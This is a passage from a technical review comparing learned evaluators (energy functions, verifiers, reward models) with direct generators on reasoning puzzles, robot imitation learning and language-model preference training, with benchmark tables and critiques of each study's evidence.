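| Copying edge values | 0.3016 | 0.3124 | 0.3113 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |
| Connected components | 0.1796 | 0.3460 | 0.2766 | 0.1424 | 0.2171 |
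| Shortest paths | 0.1233 | 1.4089 | 0.1083 | 0.0274 | 0.0464 |

On harder addition problems, IREM's error is more than 300 times smaller than the feedforward network's. Du and colleagues attribute this to computation. Each problem contains two lists of 400 numbers, but the hidden layers have only 512 units, so a network has to work through the numbers in several passes. A simpler objective can't explain the difference, because checking a sum requires doing the addition.

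Matrix inversion is a better test of the claim because the rule for checking an inverse is much simpler than a procedure for computing one: multiply the two matrices and compare the result with the identity matrix. Yet IREM beats the feedforward network by only 3% on the harder matrices, and both networks' errors are about 19 times larger than on matrices like those in training.

The baselines were also weak. None of them could copy a graph's edge values from input to output, even at sizes they had trained on, so IREM's advantage on that task is poor evidence that it transfers better to larger graphs. On shortest paths, the LSTM's error fell slightly on the larger graphs while IREM's rose by about 70%, though IREM remained more accurate. IREM did make better use of extra steps, and still worked on graphs of 30 nodes, where the LSTM failed.

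Du and colleagues say that their method, IREM, gains little on problems with short answers, such as whether a list contains an even number of 1s, and struggles when answers are discrete.

### From smooth landscapes to sharp ones

*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) introduced IRED, a successor to IREM that is better at handling discrete values such as Sudoku digits. IRED trains an energy function with two losses and doesn't need to differentiate through a search.

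The *denoising loss* teaches the energy which way to move. It takes a correct answer y*, shrinks it, and adds random noise ε:

ỹ = √(1 − σ²) y* + σε

Here σ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. Training reduces ‖∇E(x, ỹ) − ε‖² so that the slope of the energy at ỹ matches the noise ε. The search steps against this slope, so each step removes some noise.

A correct slope around the right answer doesn't guarantee that this answer has the lowest energy overall. The *contrastive loss* deals with that by comparing the correct answer, with energy E⁺, to a corrupted one, with energy E⁻:

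−log [ e^(−E⁺) / (e^(−E⁺) + e^(−E⁻)) ]

The loss is 0.69 when the two energies are equal and 0.05 when the correct answer's energy is lower by 3. Unlike IREM's training, this loss directly teaches the network to give bad answers higher energy than correct ones.

IRED also learns ten energy landscapes instead of one, each with its own noise level, σ. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, 1 and −1. With σ = 0.9, the noise blurs them into a single broad valley centred on 0, which a search can reach from any starting point. With σ = 0.1, there are two narrow valleys close to 1 and −1. The search begins on the smoothest landscape, takes several downhill steps, and uses the result as its starting point on the next landscape. It rejects any step that would raise the energy.

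The Sudoku training puzzles had 31 to 42 clues, and the harder test puzzles had 17 to 34. The baselines included a recurrent relational network, which refines its answer over repeated steps, and SAT-Net, which contains a differentiable logic solver.

| Method | Standard puzzles solved | Harder puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| IRED | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Recurrent relational network | 99.8% | 28.6% |
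| IREM | 93.5% | 24.6% |
| Diffusion model | 66.1% | 10.3% |
| SAT-Net | 98.3% | 3.2% |

IRED has a large lead on the harder puzzles but did slightly worse than the recurrent network on the standard ones, so the lead can't come from a general difference in quality. Having an energy function was not enough to produce it, because IREM also learns an energy and descends it, and it did worse than the recurrent network on both sets.

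An ablation of IRED suggests that much of the gain came from the search. A version that followed the noisy steps of an ordinary diffusion model, with one step per landscape and no contrastive loss, solved 35.0% of the harder puzzles. Replacing the noisy steps with plain gradient descent raised this to 45.1%, and taking several steps per landscape raised it to 59.7%. The contrastive loss, which trains the evaluator to rank whole answers, added the last 2.4 points. It helped more on a path-finding task, where it raised success on larger graphs from 87.9% to 91.9%.

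Some of the remaining failures come from the evaluator. Du and colleagues found that IRED sometimes gives an invalid board a lower energy than the correct one, and more searching can't fix that.

IRED's other results are less striking. On harder matrix inversion, its error is only slightly lower than IREM's. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40 reduces IRED's error only from 0.2110 to 0.2063. In the path-finding task, its success rate fell only from 92.6% on graphs of 15 nodes to 91.9% on graphs of 25. The diffusion model didn't get worse on the larger graphs, although it was right only about 46% of the time. The larger graphs are therefore weak evidence about which method transfers better.

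### Adding up energies for single constraints

IREM and IRED score complete answers, so they have to learn all of a puzzle's rules together. Dai and Du describe adding up copies of an energy for a single constraint, which leaves far fewer cases to learn. In a 3-SAT formula with 91 clauses, each clause has one of eight patterns of negations, so there are 8⁹¹, or about 10⁸², combinations of patterns. Learning each clause separately reduces this to 91 × 8 = 728 cases. Because every clause follows the same rule, all 91 can share one energy, which needs to cover only the eight patterns.

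The plain sum isn't always the right one. If E(y) is low for answers that are plausible in general and E(y | c) is low for plausible answers that meet condition c, the combined energy should be

E(y) + [E(y | c₁) − E(y)] + [E(y | c₂) − E(y)] + …

so that general plausibility counts only once. In a puzzle where every filled-in grid is equally plausible beforehand, E(y) is constant and makes no difference. Like the count of cases, the formula also assumes that the conditions are independent given the answer.

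Separately trained energies may have different scales, too. This matters because learned energies aren't exact. If every energy were exactly 0 for a satisfied constraint and positive for a broken one, any solution would have a total of 0, whatever the scales. Suppose instead that a learned energy is 1 for a broken clause and anywhere from 0 to 0.02 for a satisfied one. With 20 clauses, the errors add up to at most 0.4, so every solution has a lower total than every non-solution. With 91 clauses, they could reach 1.82, and an answer that breaks a clause could have a lower total than a solution.

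Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, tested the idea on several kinds of puzzle. Sums of energies have many local minima, so they search with a population of candidates, which they call particles. The particles start as random noise, and at each of 100 noise levels the search does the following:

1. Score every particle with the summed energy.
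2. Draw a new population at random, favouring particles with low energy.
3. Add some noise to each one, so that copies of the same particle drift apart.
4. Move each particle one step downhill.

#### Eight queens

The goal of the 8-queens puzzle is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Oarga and Du trained an energy function on the eight rows of one solved board, with empty rows and rows with two queens as bad examples. They then applied it to every row, column and diagonal. Of 100 boards that their search produced, 97 were valid. The best competing solver, also trained on a single board, produced 41 valid boards.

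This summed energy applies the wrong rule to diagonals by favouring exactly one queen on each, although any solution leaves 14 of the 30 diagonals empty. Oarga and Du tried a separate energy for diagonals, but it worked less well. The shared energy is still lowest on average for correct boards, at 130.8, compared with 137.3 for boards with one misplaced queen and 151.4 for random placements.

The result depends heavily on how many particles the search uses. Only 9 of 100 boards were valid with 8 particles and 34 with 64 particles, fewer than the best baseline's 41. Generating 25 boards with 1,024 particles took 85 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds for that baseline.

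A recurrent network called Deep Thinking also solved 8-queens, but it always gave the same board. A network could do this by memorising, since there was only one training board and the input never varied. In the same comparison, the summed energy found 37 different solutions.

#### 3-SAT

For 3-SAT, the learner was trained on single clauses and tested on formulas with about as many clauses per variable as the hardest random formulas. The table gives the number of formulas solved out of 100. NeuroSAT and NSNet are the specialised neural solvers.

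| Method | 20 variables, 91 clauses | 50 variables, 218 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Summed energy, 8 particles | 30 | 2 |
| Summed energy, 128 particles | 78 | 18 |
| Summed energy, 1,024 particles | 91 | 43 |
| NSNet | 58 | 37 |
| NeuroSAT | 8 | 0 |

The summed energy's lead over NSNet shrinks from 33 formulas to 6 as the formulas grow. NSNet solved about 64% as many of the larger formulas as of the smaller ones, while the summed energy solved 47% as many. If learning single clauses were the key to handling larger problems, one would expect the summed energy to decline less than NSNet, though the larger formulas may need more than 1,024 particles. The summed energy's failures were still close to correct, as its answers broke fewer than one of the 218 clauses on average, compared with more than three for NSNet.

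These energies had also received further training on complete solutions. Without it, the summed energy solved 57 of the smaller formulas, almost as many as NSNet, which solved 58. Much of its advantage at this size therefore came from training on whole problems, as the other solvers did, and not from training on single clauses.

#### Graph colouring and crosswords

In graph colouring, neighbouring nodes must have different colours. The model learned an energy function from single edges, and the energies were summed over all the edges in a graph. The score is the number of conflicts, which are edges whose two ends have the same colour. The summed energy did better than the other neural methods on most graphs. The exception was the larger graphs from the Holme–Kim family of random graphs, where a graph network called GNN-GCP left 55.2 conflicts on average and the summed energy left 59.0. With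 only five graphs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The summed energy's wins over the baselines are less impressive when compared with random colouring. The largest benchmark graph has 1,629 edges and needs 13 colours, so random colouring would leave about 125 conflicts. The summed energy left 69 and GNN-GCP left 667. On a graph based on queens' moves, with 728 edges and nine colours, random colouring would leave about 81 conflicts and the summed energy left 73. Beating these baselines therefore doesn't show that the method can colour a graph without conflicts.

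The summed energy did comparatively worse on crosswords, whose clues are less precise than a rule about queens. It got more letters right than Tree of Thought, a search method for language models (80.4% compared with 78.0%), but fewer words (50.5% compared with 60.0%).

The researchers chose how to divide each of these puzzles. They decided that a board consists of rows, columns and diagonals, that one energy function would score all three, and, except for crosswords, what a bad example looks like. For 3-SAT, the learner then had to learn only the eight-row table for a single clause. These experiments are good evidence that small evaluators can be reused once someone has divided the problem into the right parts, but they don't test whether a network would find those parts by itself.

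### Recurrent networks without an energy

A network can also apply the same layers repeatedly and output the result without computing a score. Oarga and Du cite Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who trained recurrent networks on easy problems and ran them on harder ones. Bansal's group also worked on a failure called overthinking, in which answers get worse when the network runs longer than it did in training. The LSTM that IREM outperformed was not one of these networks, so that comparison understates what recurrence can do.

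Interest in such networks grew in 2025 with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes HRM as a small recurrent model that learns hard puzzles from about a thousand examples. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), also from 2025, reduces HRM to a single two-layer network that alternately updates a scratchpad and an answer. TRM solves 87.4% of the difficult puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme with 5 to 7 million parameters and no energy function.

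Repetition also helps other kinds of model. *Masked diffusion models* fill in hidden cells over several rounds. In *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), an ordinary model produced valid 25 by 25 Sudoku grids 2.0% of the time when 90% of the cells were hidden. A version that looped through its layers three times did so 52.2% of the time. This gain is larger than IRED's lead over the recurrent relational network, and the looped model used no evaluator.

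*Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) presents a Sudoku solver that has no energy function and removes noise while carrying a hidden memory from step to step. Its performance depends on training with noise levels in order, which suggests that IRED's progression from smooth to sharp might also help solvers without an energy function.

However, a recurrent network may contain something like an evaluator even if nobody trained one. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) describes a network of interacting oscillators that learns only to output correct Sudoku grids. A fixed formula from physics gives the oscillators' energy, which tends to be low when the grid is right. Running the network from many starting points and keeping the answer with the lowest energy improved accuracy, while averaging the answers didn't. So comparing energy methods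 with recurrent networks doesn't strictly isolate the effect of having an evaluator.

### Replacing the energy and keeping everything else

The most direct test of the rival explanation would change a recurrent solver's update rule and leave the rest alone. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, did this. Their system keeps an internal state z, from which it reads off an answer, and updates the state by descending a learned energy:

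z ← z − α∇E(z; x)

A TRM-like network would compute the new state directly. Both versions were trained the same way and had nearly the same number of parameters, 1.8 million and 1.7 million. With one attempt per puzzle, the energy version solved 98.96% of Sudoku-Extreme and the direct version solved 60.05%. With five attempts, they solved 99.79% and 76.59%. Repeated computation can't explain the gap, because both versions loop.

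But Chen and colleagues had developed the shared procedure for the energy version. It includes a loss that trains the state to settle when the answer is correct and to keep moving when it isn't. Without that loss, the energy version falls to 45.32%, below the direct version that still has it. TRM, with its own training procedure and a larger network, reaches 87.4%. Comparing the energy and direct versions shows that an energy helps a great deal within this design, but not how well the direct version would do with a design developed for it.

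The difference is also smaller on other puzzles. On Maze-Hard, where the task is to find a shortest path, the energy version solved 87.4% of mazes in one attempt, and a looped model without an explicit energy solved 86.7%. Both results varied by more than a percentage point between training runs.

The system can use its learned energy to choose between answers and decide when to stop, which a direct update doesn't allow. In its final form, it runs five times on each puzzle, keeps the answer with the lowest energy and solves 99.9% of Sudoku-Extreme. It can also stop when the slope of the energy becomes small, which cuts its computation by a factor of about 11 without lowering accuracy. Each training step takes more computation, however, because training has to differentiate the slope itself.

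Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard test models on new puzzles of the same size as those in training. None of these experiments that swapped the update rule used larger boards than those in training, so they measure accuracy on similar problems. The tests on harder puzzles compared systems that differed in several ways at once.

They also don't extend to everyday language. Gladstone and colleagues introduced Energy-Based Transformers in 2025 to try to apply the same principle to language and vision models. According to Dai and Du, these models learn an energy over an input and a candidate prediction. They can use extra computation to take more downhill steps for one candidate, or to try several candidates and pick the one with the lowest energy. The same two uses of search improved IRED and the summed energies, so comparing such a model with an ordinary transformer that answers in one pass wouldn't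 separate the benefit of the energy from that of the extra computation.

### An energy small enough to read

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes the evaluator as simple as possible. Its system, CRAM, is a trainable version of an energy function from the 1980s and uses no deep network. For Sudoku, each pair of cells has a table that gives a penalty for every combination of digits, and a grid's energy is essentially the sum of the penalties for the digits it contains.

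Training takes a solved grid and, for each cell in turn, adjusts the energy function to give the correct digit a lower energy than the other eight, given the rest of the grid. To solve a new puzzle, the program runs a search that is never used in training. It keeps the clues fixed, fills the other cells at random and changes one cell at a time, mostly to lower the energy. It stops when the energy is as low as that of the solved training grids.

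CRAM trained in 42 milliseconds and solved 99.996% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Hoover and colleagues also retrained several looped models. The table gives averages over three training runs. Maze-Unique is a set of mazes with a single path between two points.

| Method | Explicit energy | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | No | 54.6% | 40.0% |
| TRM | No | 85.7% | 92.2% |
| Tiny Recursive Message Passing | No | 99.87% | 99.2% |
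| Energy-Based Reasoner | Yes | 99.85% | 89.8% |
| CRAM | Yes | 99.996% | 100% |

A recurrent network without an energy matched the Energy-Based Reasoner on Sudoku and did better on mazes. Some of the maze results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for TRM. Still, the results show that a solver does not need an explicit energy to do well on these puzzles.

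CRAM provides better evidence for the argument from simplicity. It was not given the pairs of cells that constrain each other, but in every training run it learned to penalise equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs that share a row, column or box, and set all other penalties to zero. It reached 98% accuracy after seeing 30 different puzzles, each in 100 equivalent versions, while the Energy-Based Reasoner needed 700. Both systems learn an energy, so the difference comes from the simpler form of CRAM's energy, not from learning an evaluator instead of a generator. With fewer than ten puzzles, TRM did best, because CRAM often settled on wrong grids.

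Hoover and colleagues also trained CRAM's energy in other ways, which gives a cleaner comparison between learning to score and learning to solve. Learning to score the digits of finished grids reached 99% accuracy in 48 milliseconds. Learning to solve by differentiating through a complete ten-step search took about five hours and solved only 48.8% of puzzles, but differentiating through just one step reached 99% in 4.4 seconds.

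All of these results depend on an energy function whose form suits the puzzles. Sudoku's rules apply to pairs of cells, and an energy function with a single hand-set penalty solves every test puzzle. Hoover and colleagues conclude that high scores on these benchmarks show only that a model has learned a few pairwise rules. CRAM's Sudoku penalties are also tied to particular cells, so someone would have to decide how to share them before applying them to a 16 by 16 grid.

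Maze-Hard doesn't fit this form because whether a square lies on the shortest path depends on its distance from the goal, which isn't visible in any pair of squares. CRAM needs extra hidden variables to represent these distances, and with them it solves nearly all of the 1,000 test mazes. Hoover and colleagues used knowledge of the task to design those variables, and they describe learning them without that knowledge as an open problem.

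## Robots that score actions instead of outputting them

In the puzzles, an evaluator could be simple because the rules were short. Robot control gives a second reason to learn a score. The right action can change abruptly as the robot's surroundings change, and a smooth score can represent such a jump more easily than a smooth policy that outputs actions directly. This advantage comes from the function's shape, so it could hold even when the objective takes as long to describe as the policy.

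### Steering round a pillar

Suppose a robot is driving towards a pillar. Let o be the pillar's position relative to the robot's path, positive if it is to the right, and let a be the steering, from −1 for hard left to 1 for hard right. An expert steers hard away from the pillar, so a is −1 when o is positive and 1 when o is negative. When the pillar is straight ahead, either direction works and the expert picks one at random.

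As in LeCun and colleagues' obstacle example, a generator that minimises squared error averages the expert's two actions at o = 0, 1 and −1, so it outputs a = 0 and the robot drives into the pillar. The problem remains even if the expert always goes left at o = 0, because a continuous function that equals 1 on one side of the jump and −1 on the other has to pass through 0. The network can narrow the range of o that leads to a collision only by being steep. For example, it needs a slope of magnitude 200 to get from 1 to −1 while o changes by 0.01.

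Now take the energy

E(o, a) = (a² − 1)² + o·a

At o = 0, the energy is 0 for hard left and hard right, and 1 for straight ahead. At o = 0.1, it is −0.1 for left, 0.1 for right and still 1 for straight ahead. At o = −0.1, the values for left and right swap. As the pillar moves across, the depths of the two valleys change only slightly, but the lowest point jumps from one valley to the other. Near the jump, the slope of the energy stays below 2.

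However, the search has to check both valleys, because the right-hand valley is still there at o = 0.5, and gradient descent that started in it would steer towards the pillar.

Some generators also avoid averaging, either by outputting separate probabilities for left and right or by taking a random number as an extra input and using it to pick a side. The example is therefore an argument against squared-error regression, and only indirectly for evaluators.

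### Implicit Behavioral Cloning

Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, prove a general version of this. If a rule assigns one or more acceptable actions to each observation, and its graph includes its own boundary points, then some continuous energy function has its lowest points at exactly the acceptable actions. The proof uses the distance from an observation-action pair (o, a) to the nearest acceptable pair as the energy. This distance is 0 for acceptable actions and positive for all others, and its slope never exceeds 1, however abruptly the acceptable actions jump as the observation changes.

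A second theorem covers learned energy functions, which are always approximations. If the approximation is close enough, the chosen action is nearly right for the current observation or for a very similar one. The robot might go left when the pillar is slightly left of centre, but it won't go straight ahead.

The theorems show that a suitable energy exists, but not that training will find it. The energy in the proof is also no simpler than the policy, because it is built from the full set of acceptable actions. An energy fitted to an expert's actions depends on the expert's surroundings, as the advantage function does. Implicit Behavioral Cloning (IBC) therefore tests whether scoring helps a robot copy an expert, and provides little evidence about whether an objective transfers to new dynamics.

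For each observation, IBC's training lowers the energy of the demonstrated action relative to other actions. It uses the same kind of contrastive loss as IRED, but with many bad answers at once. To act, the robot either samples candidate actions and narrows the search to those with low energy, or follows the energy's slope downward with some added noise. Florence and colleagues compared IBC with regression networks of almost identical design. The scores below include partial credit on some tasks.

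| Task | Energy | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a target, from images (simulated) | 100% | 87.0% |
| Scoop particles into bowls with two arms (simulated) | 78.2% | 63.9% |
| Push a red block, then a green one (real) | 85.0% | 35.0% |
| Push both blocks in either order (real) | 88.3% | 55.0% |
| Insert a block with 1 mm to spare (real) | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Sort blue blocks from yellow ones (real) | 48.3% | 19.6% |

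The results on a standard set of human demonstrations were less consistent. The energy-based policy did better than regression on four tasks and worse on three.

Two further tests separate the possible causes. In the first, a simulated particle had to head for one goal and then switch abruptly to another. The best action changed suddenly at the switch, but there was only ever one best action. With 2,000 demonstrations, the energy policy reached 95% success in up to 16 dimensions, while regression reached it in up to 8.

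In the second experiment, a network had to report the coordinates of a green dot in an image, so the correct output changed smoothly and each image had only one right answer. With 10 training images, regression did poorly even at positions between the training examples. With 30, it worked at those positions but still failed outside the area the examples covered. The energy version worked well in both regions, and with little data its squared error was 10 to 100 times lower. This is the paper's best evidence that an evaluator can need fewer examples and extrapolate further. One plausible reason is that checking whether a dot is at a given position is easier than working out where it is. But the experiment used convolutional networks, which are known to be bad at outputting coordinates, so the gap may be smaller on other problems.

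Florence and colleagues acknowledge that the energy policies needed more computation in both training and use. They didn't compare these policies with a regression network that refined its answer over several steps.

### Training problems

In *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies*, Ta, Cousineau and colleagues (2022) tried to improve the method and found that its theory didn't explain its results. Florence and colleagues had presented the loss as an approximation to maximum likelihood, but this is correct only if the bad actions are spread uniformly over all possible actions. Their gradient-based sampler also added the wrong amount of noise, yet training worked less well when Ta and colleagues corrected it.

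They also trained an energy function over observations and actions jointly. It fitted the training data after a few passes but generalised very poorly, because training had treated every unseen observation as a bad example. They concluded that many energy functions can fit the same demonstrations, and that there was no known principle for selecting the ones that generalise.

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that IBC's training loss could fall smoothly while it got no better at reproducing the training actions. Its success rate also went up and down during training. Florence and colleagues had dealt with this by testing every saved version of the network and reporting the best result, but testing that many versions takes a lot of work on a real robot.

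Chi and colleagues trace the instability to the bad examples. Turning energies into probabilities requires a total, Z, over all possible actions, like the total over paths in the taxi model, and training uses the bad examples to estimate Z. Their own method avoids Z by learning the slope of the log-probability with respect to the action. Since Z doesn't depend on the action, it drops out, leaving −∇E. The robot starts from a random sequence of actions and follows the learned slope to a good one.

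On a simulated can-moving task, IBC succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 96% for Diffusion Policy and 91% for a recurrent generator that outputs a mixture of possible actions, averaged over the last ten saved versions of each model. IBC did better than the recurrent generator on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, covering 84% of the target on average compared with 61%. On a harder, real-world version of Push-T, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 95% of trials and IBC in none.

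Actions have seven dimensions in the can task and two in Push-T, which may explain part of the difference. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 100 combinations to cover with bad examples in Push-T and 10 million in the can task. The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, since IBC had worked with 12-dimensional actions in the two-armed scooping task.

Diffusion Policy still searches for an action, but its network outputs a direction in which to change the action instead of a score. That output doesn't directly show which of two actions is better. In that respect, Diffusion Policy is closer to a generator that refines its output than to an evaluator.

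### Whether averaging is the real problem

Researchers often credited the success of policies like Diffusion Policy to their ability to represent several good actions for the same situation. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this on 28 benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising*. They compared flow policies, which also turn random noise into an action over several steps, with the same networks trained by ordinary regression. The two did about equally well on most tasks, and flow was clearly better only on a few that required high precision.

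They then looked for evidence that the flow policies had learned several distinct actions:

- **Sampling at a point of symmetry.** In Push-T, the robot can sometimes go round the block on either side. The flow policy's samples all went to the same side, although Chi and colleagues had shown Diffusion Policy using both.
- **Averaging the samples.** If a policy had learned to go both left and right, averaging 64 of its actions would be disastrous. The score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a precise insertion task.
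- **Removing variation from the demonstrations.** With human demonstrations of the insertion task, flow succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58%. With demonstrations from an expert that always acted the same way in the same situation, the figures were 72% and 64%.

The gap in the last test shrank from 20 points to 8, so variation between demonstrations may account for much of it, but not all. Pan and colleagues also show that regression outputs an action between the two when the data contain two different actions for the same observation. They think this seldom happens on the benchmarks because observations have many dimensions and demonstrations are few, so two demonstrations rarely show different actions in nearly the same situation.

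Sudden jumps in action don't explain the flow policies' advantage either. When the researchers disturbed the robot slightly, its next action changed more under the regression policies than under the flow policies.

An experiment to find the actual cause used a policy with just two steps. The first step predicts an action from the observation. The second takes the observation and 0.9 times that prediction, and predicts the action again. During training, the second step instead receives a noisy version of the expert's action, and both steps learn to output the original action. This policy performed as well as flow. Adding noise without the second step did no better than regression, and adding the second step without noise did worse. All three kinds of policy had the same error on held-out demonstrations, so the benefit seems to come from keeping actions plausible when the observation is unfamiliar.

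IBC also refines its actions over many steps and trains on random actions, so its advantage over single-pass regression may have a similar cause. This is a conjecture, because Pan and colleagues didn't test energy policies. But their results weaken the practical case for using an energy function to avoid averaging, at least on standard benchmarks.

### Choosing among a policy's suggestions

Evaluators have since returned to robotics as verifiers, which choose among actions proposed by a policy. A *vision-language-action model* is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *DiVeR* (2026) describes the usual way to add a verifier, which is to sample several short action sequences from the policy, score each one, and carry out the highest-scoring one. The verifier then only has to rank actions that are likely under the policy, whereas IBC's energy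 has to be accurate for every possible action. *Looking Back to Move Forward* (2026) uses a small energy function as the verifier, on the grounds that it needs to rank the candidates, not estimate a reward accurately.

Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, justify this approach with the idea from complexity theory that checking a solution is often easier than generating one. They sampled actions from OpenVLA, an existing policy, in situations from recorded demonstrations. In each pair of samples, they labelled the one closer to the demonstrator's action as better. They trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 20 million of these comparisons.

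On a real robot, they tested four tasks with unfamiliar instructions, objects or distractors, ten times each:

| Method | Success on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA alone | 35% |
| OpenVLA with V-GPS, an earlier learned value function | 30% |
| OpenVLA with RoboMonkey | 60% |

RoboMonkey's gain on familiar tasks in simulation was smaller, at 9 percentage points. Kwok and colleagues conclude that their verifier is "significantly less sensitive to distribution shifts than the base policy". That may be true, but the 60% and 35% success rates come from only 40 trials each (24 and 14 successes), and the verifier added a second large model and extra computation at every step. V-GPS, which is also an evaluator, didn't help.

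The labelling also makes simplicity an unlikely explanation. A verifier that learned the labels perfectly would rank actions by their distance from the demonstrator's, just as the regression energy does. To do that, it would have to predict the demonstrator's action, which is what the policy is trained to do.

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*. They took a set of demonstrations with 16 rewordings of each instruction and used it either to train an existing policy, π₀, further or to train a verifier, CoVer, which learns to pick the right action for each image and instruction from among many. At test time, a vision-language model rewords the instruction eight ways, π₀ proposes five actions for each, and CoVer chooses among the 40. They ran the tests in simulation with deliberately awkward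 instructions, and the unfamiliar scenes contained new objects and distractors.

| Method | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π₀ with further training | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π₀ with RoboMonkey's verifier | 7.5% | 24.7% |
| π₀ with CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| π₀ with further training and CoVer | 65.5% | 62.0% |

By the paper's estimate, training CoVer took about a quarter as much computation as training the policy on the reworded instructions. The headline gains of 22 and 13 points come from the last row, which combines both methods. CoVer alone beat further training by 13 points in familiar scenes and 12 in unfamiliar ones. So on this data, learning a verifier gave more improvement for less computation, but its advantage was no larger out of distribution.

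The comparison is unequal at test time because the policy acts on one suggestion, while CoVer chooses from 40. The rewordings can also add information. For example, the vision-language model, which could see the scene, reworded the test instruction "Strategically position the energy can on the wide platter" to mention a blue can. Picking a rewording at random didn't help (42.3% and 28.7%), so the selection matters. A fairer baseline would give the policy the same rewordings and combine its 40 suggestions without a learned score.

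RoboMonkey's verifier made π₀ perform much worse. Kwok and colleagues suggest this happened because the verifier was trained on OpenVLA's actions, which differ from π₀'s, and because it scores single steps, while π₀ plans several at once. A verifier can therefore work poorly with a generator other than the one that produced its training examples, even when the task stays the same.

Producing candidates takes most of the extra time at each step. With a newer policy, π₀.₅, sampling 16 sequences took 445 milliseconds and CoVer added only 8, because it processes the image and instruction while the policy is running. With a perfect verifier, choosing from 10,000 candidates cut OpenVLA's error by 59%. In a separate test, choosing from 16 with CoVer cut the error by 11%. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that more candidates help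 only if the verifier can recognise the good ones. It trains its verifier on the outcomes of the policy's earlier attempts, so the labels depend on what worked and not only on what a demonstrator did.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of robot verifiers, describes a system called FOREWARN that predicts the outcome of each candidate action and uses a vision-language model to score the predicted outcomes. This design is closer to Ng and Russell's original argument than RoboMonkey and CoVer, which score actions directly, because it scores outcomes and uses a separate model for the dynamics.

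## Language models: fitting a reward model first or training on preferences directly

Language models allow a closer comparison between evaluators and generators than robots do. Developers often train them on preferences, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt with the better one labelled. They can fit a reward model to the pairs and then train the language model to earn high scores from it, or train the language model on the pairs directly. Either way, the finished model answers without consulting a reward model, so extra computation at test time can't explain a difference between the two methods. Using a reward model does take more computation in training.

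### From preferences to a policy

Both routes usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1.1 gives 75%. Training a reward model means minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the labelled pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other. This is IRED's contrastive loss with rewards in place of negative energies.

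In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the language model before this training, KL measures how far the policy has moved from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The two stages together are called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

If the policy can take any form, the best one is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

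where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns this formula round:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair have the same Z(x), so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. The Bradley-Terry loss then contains only the probabilities that the two language models assign to the responses, so one can train the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model or any new samples.

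Suppose the original model gives answers A and B 50% of the time each, people prefer A 75% of the time, and β is 1. A reward model trained on these preferences learns that A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's, and the best policy for that reward gives A 75% of the time. DPO reaches the same 75% without training a separate reward model.

### Why both routes should give the same policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that this agreement holds generally under ideal conditions. The reward models and the policies must be able to express the same set of scores, and both stages must find the exact optimum. If training penalises the policy for moving away from the original model, the network must also be able to represent the best policy. The result doesn't depend on how many preferences there are or which responses they cover. Both routes minimise the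 same loss over the same set of scores, so they find the same scores, and the best policy for those scores is the one DPO would have learned.

A reward model can't add information to the preferences it learned from. Drawing new responses doesn't add any human judgements either, because the reward model labels them. Yet Swamy and colleagues cite several comparisons in which fitting a reward model first did better than training on preferences directly. The usual argument from simplicity doesn't obviously explain this, because developers often use reward models at least as large as the policy.

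The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the shared solution is good. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the only preference in the data is for the first over the second. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* points out, a policy that gives the first answer 1%, the second 0% and the third 99% minimises DPO's loss. An equally flexible reward model could make the same mistake by giving the third answer the highest score. Whether it does depends on how it generalises to answers outside the data.

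### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues tested the two routes on summaries of forum posts, using Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. For the direct route, they trained a model on human preferences with DPO. The two-stage route worked as follows:

1. Take the same starting model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single score, and train it on the same preferences.
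2. Draw 25 summaries of each post from the policy.
3. Pair the summary that the reward model scores highest with the one it scores lowest.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO.

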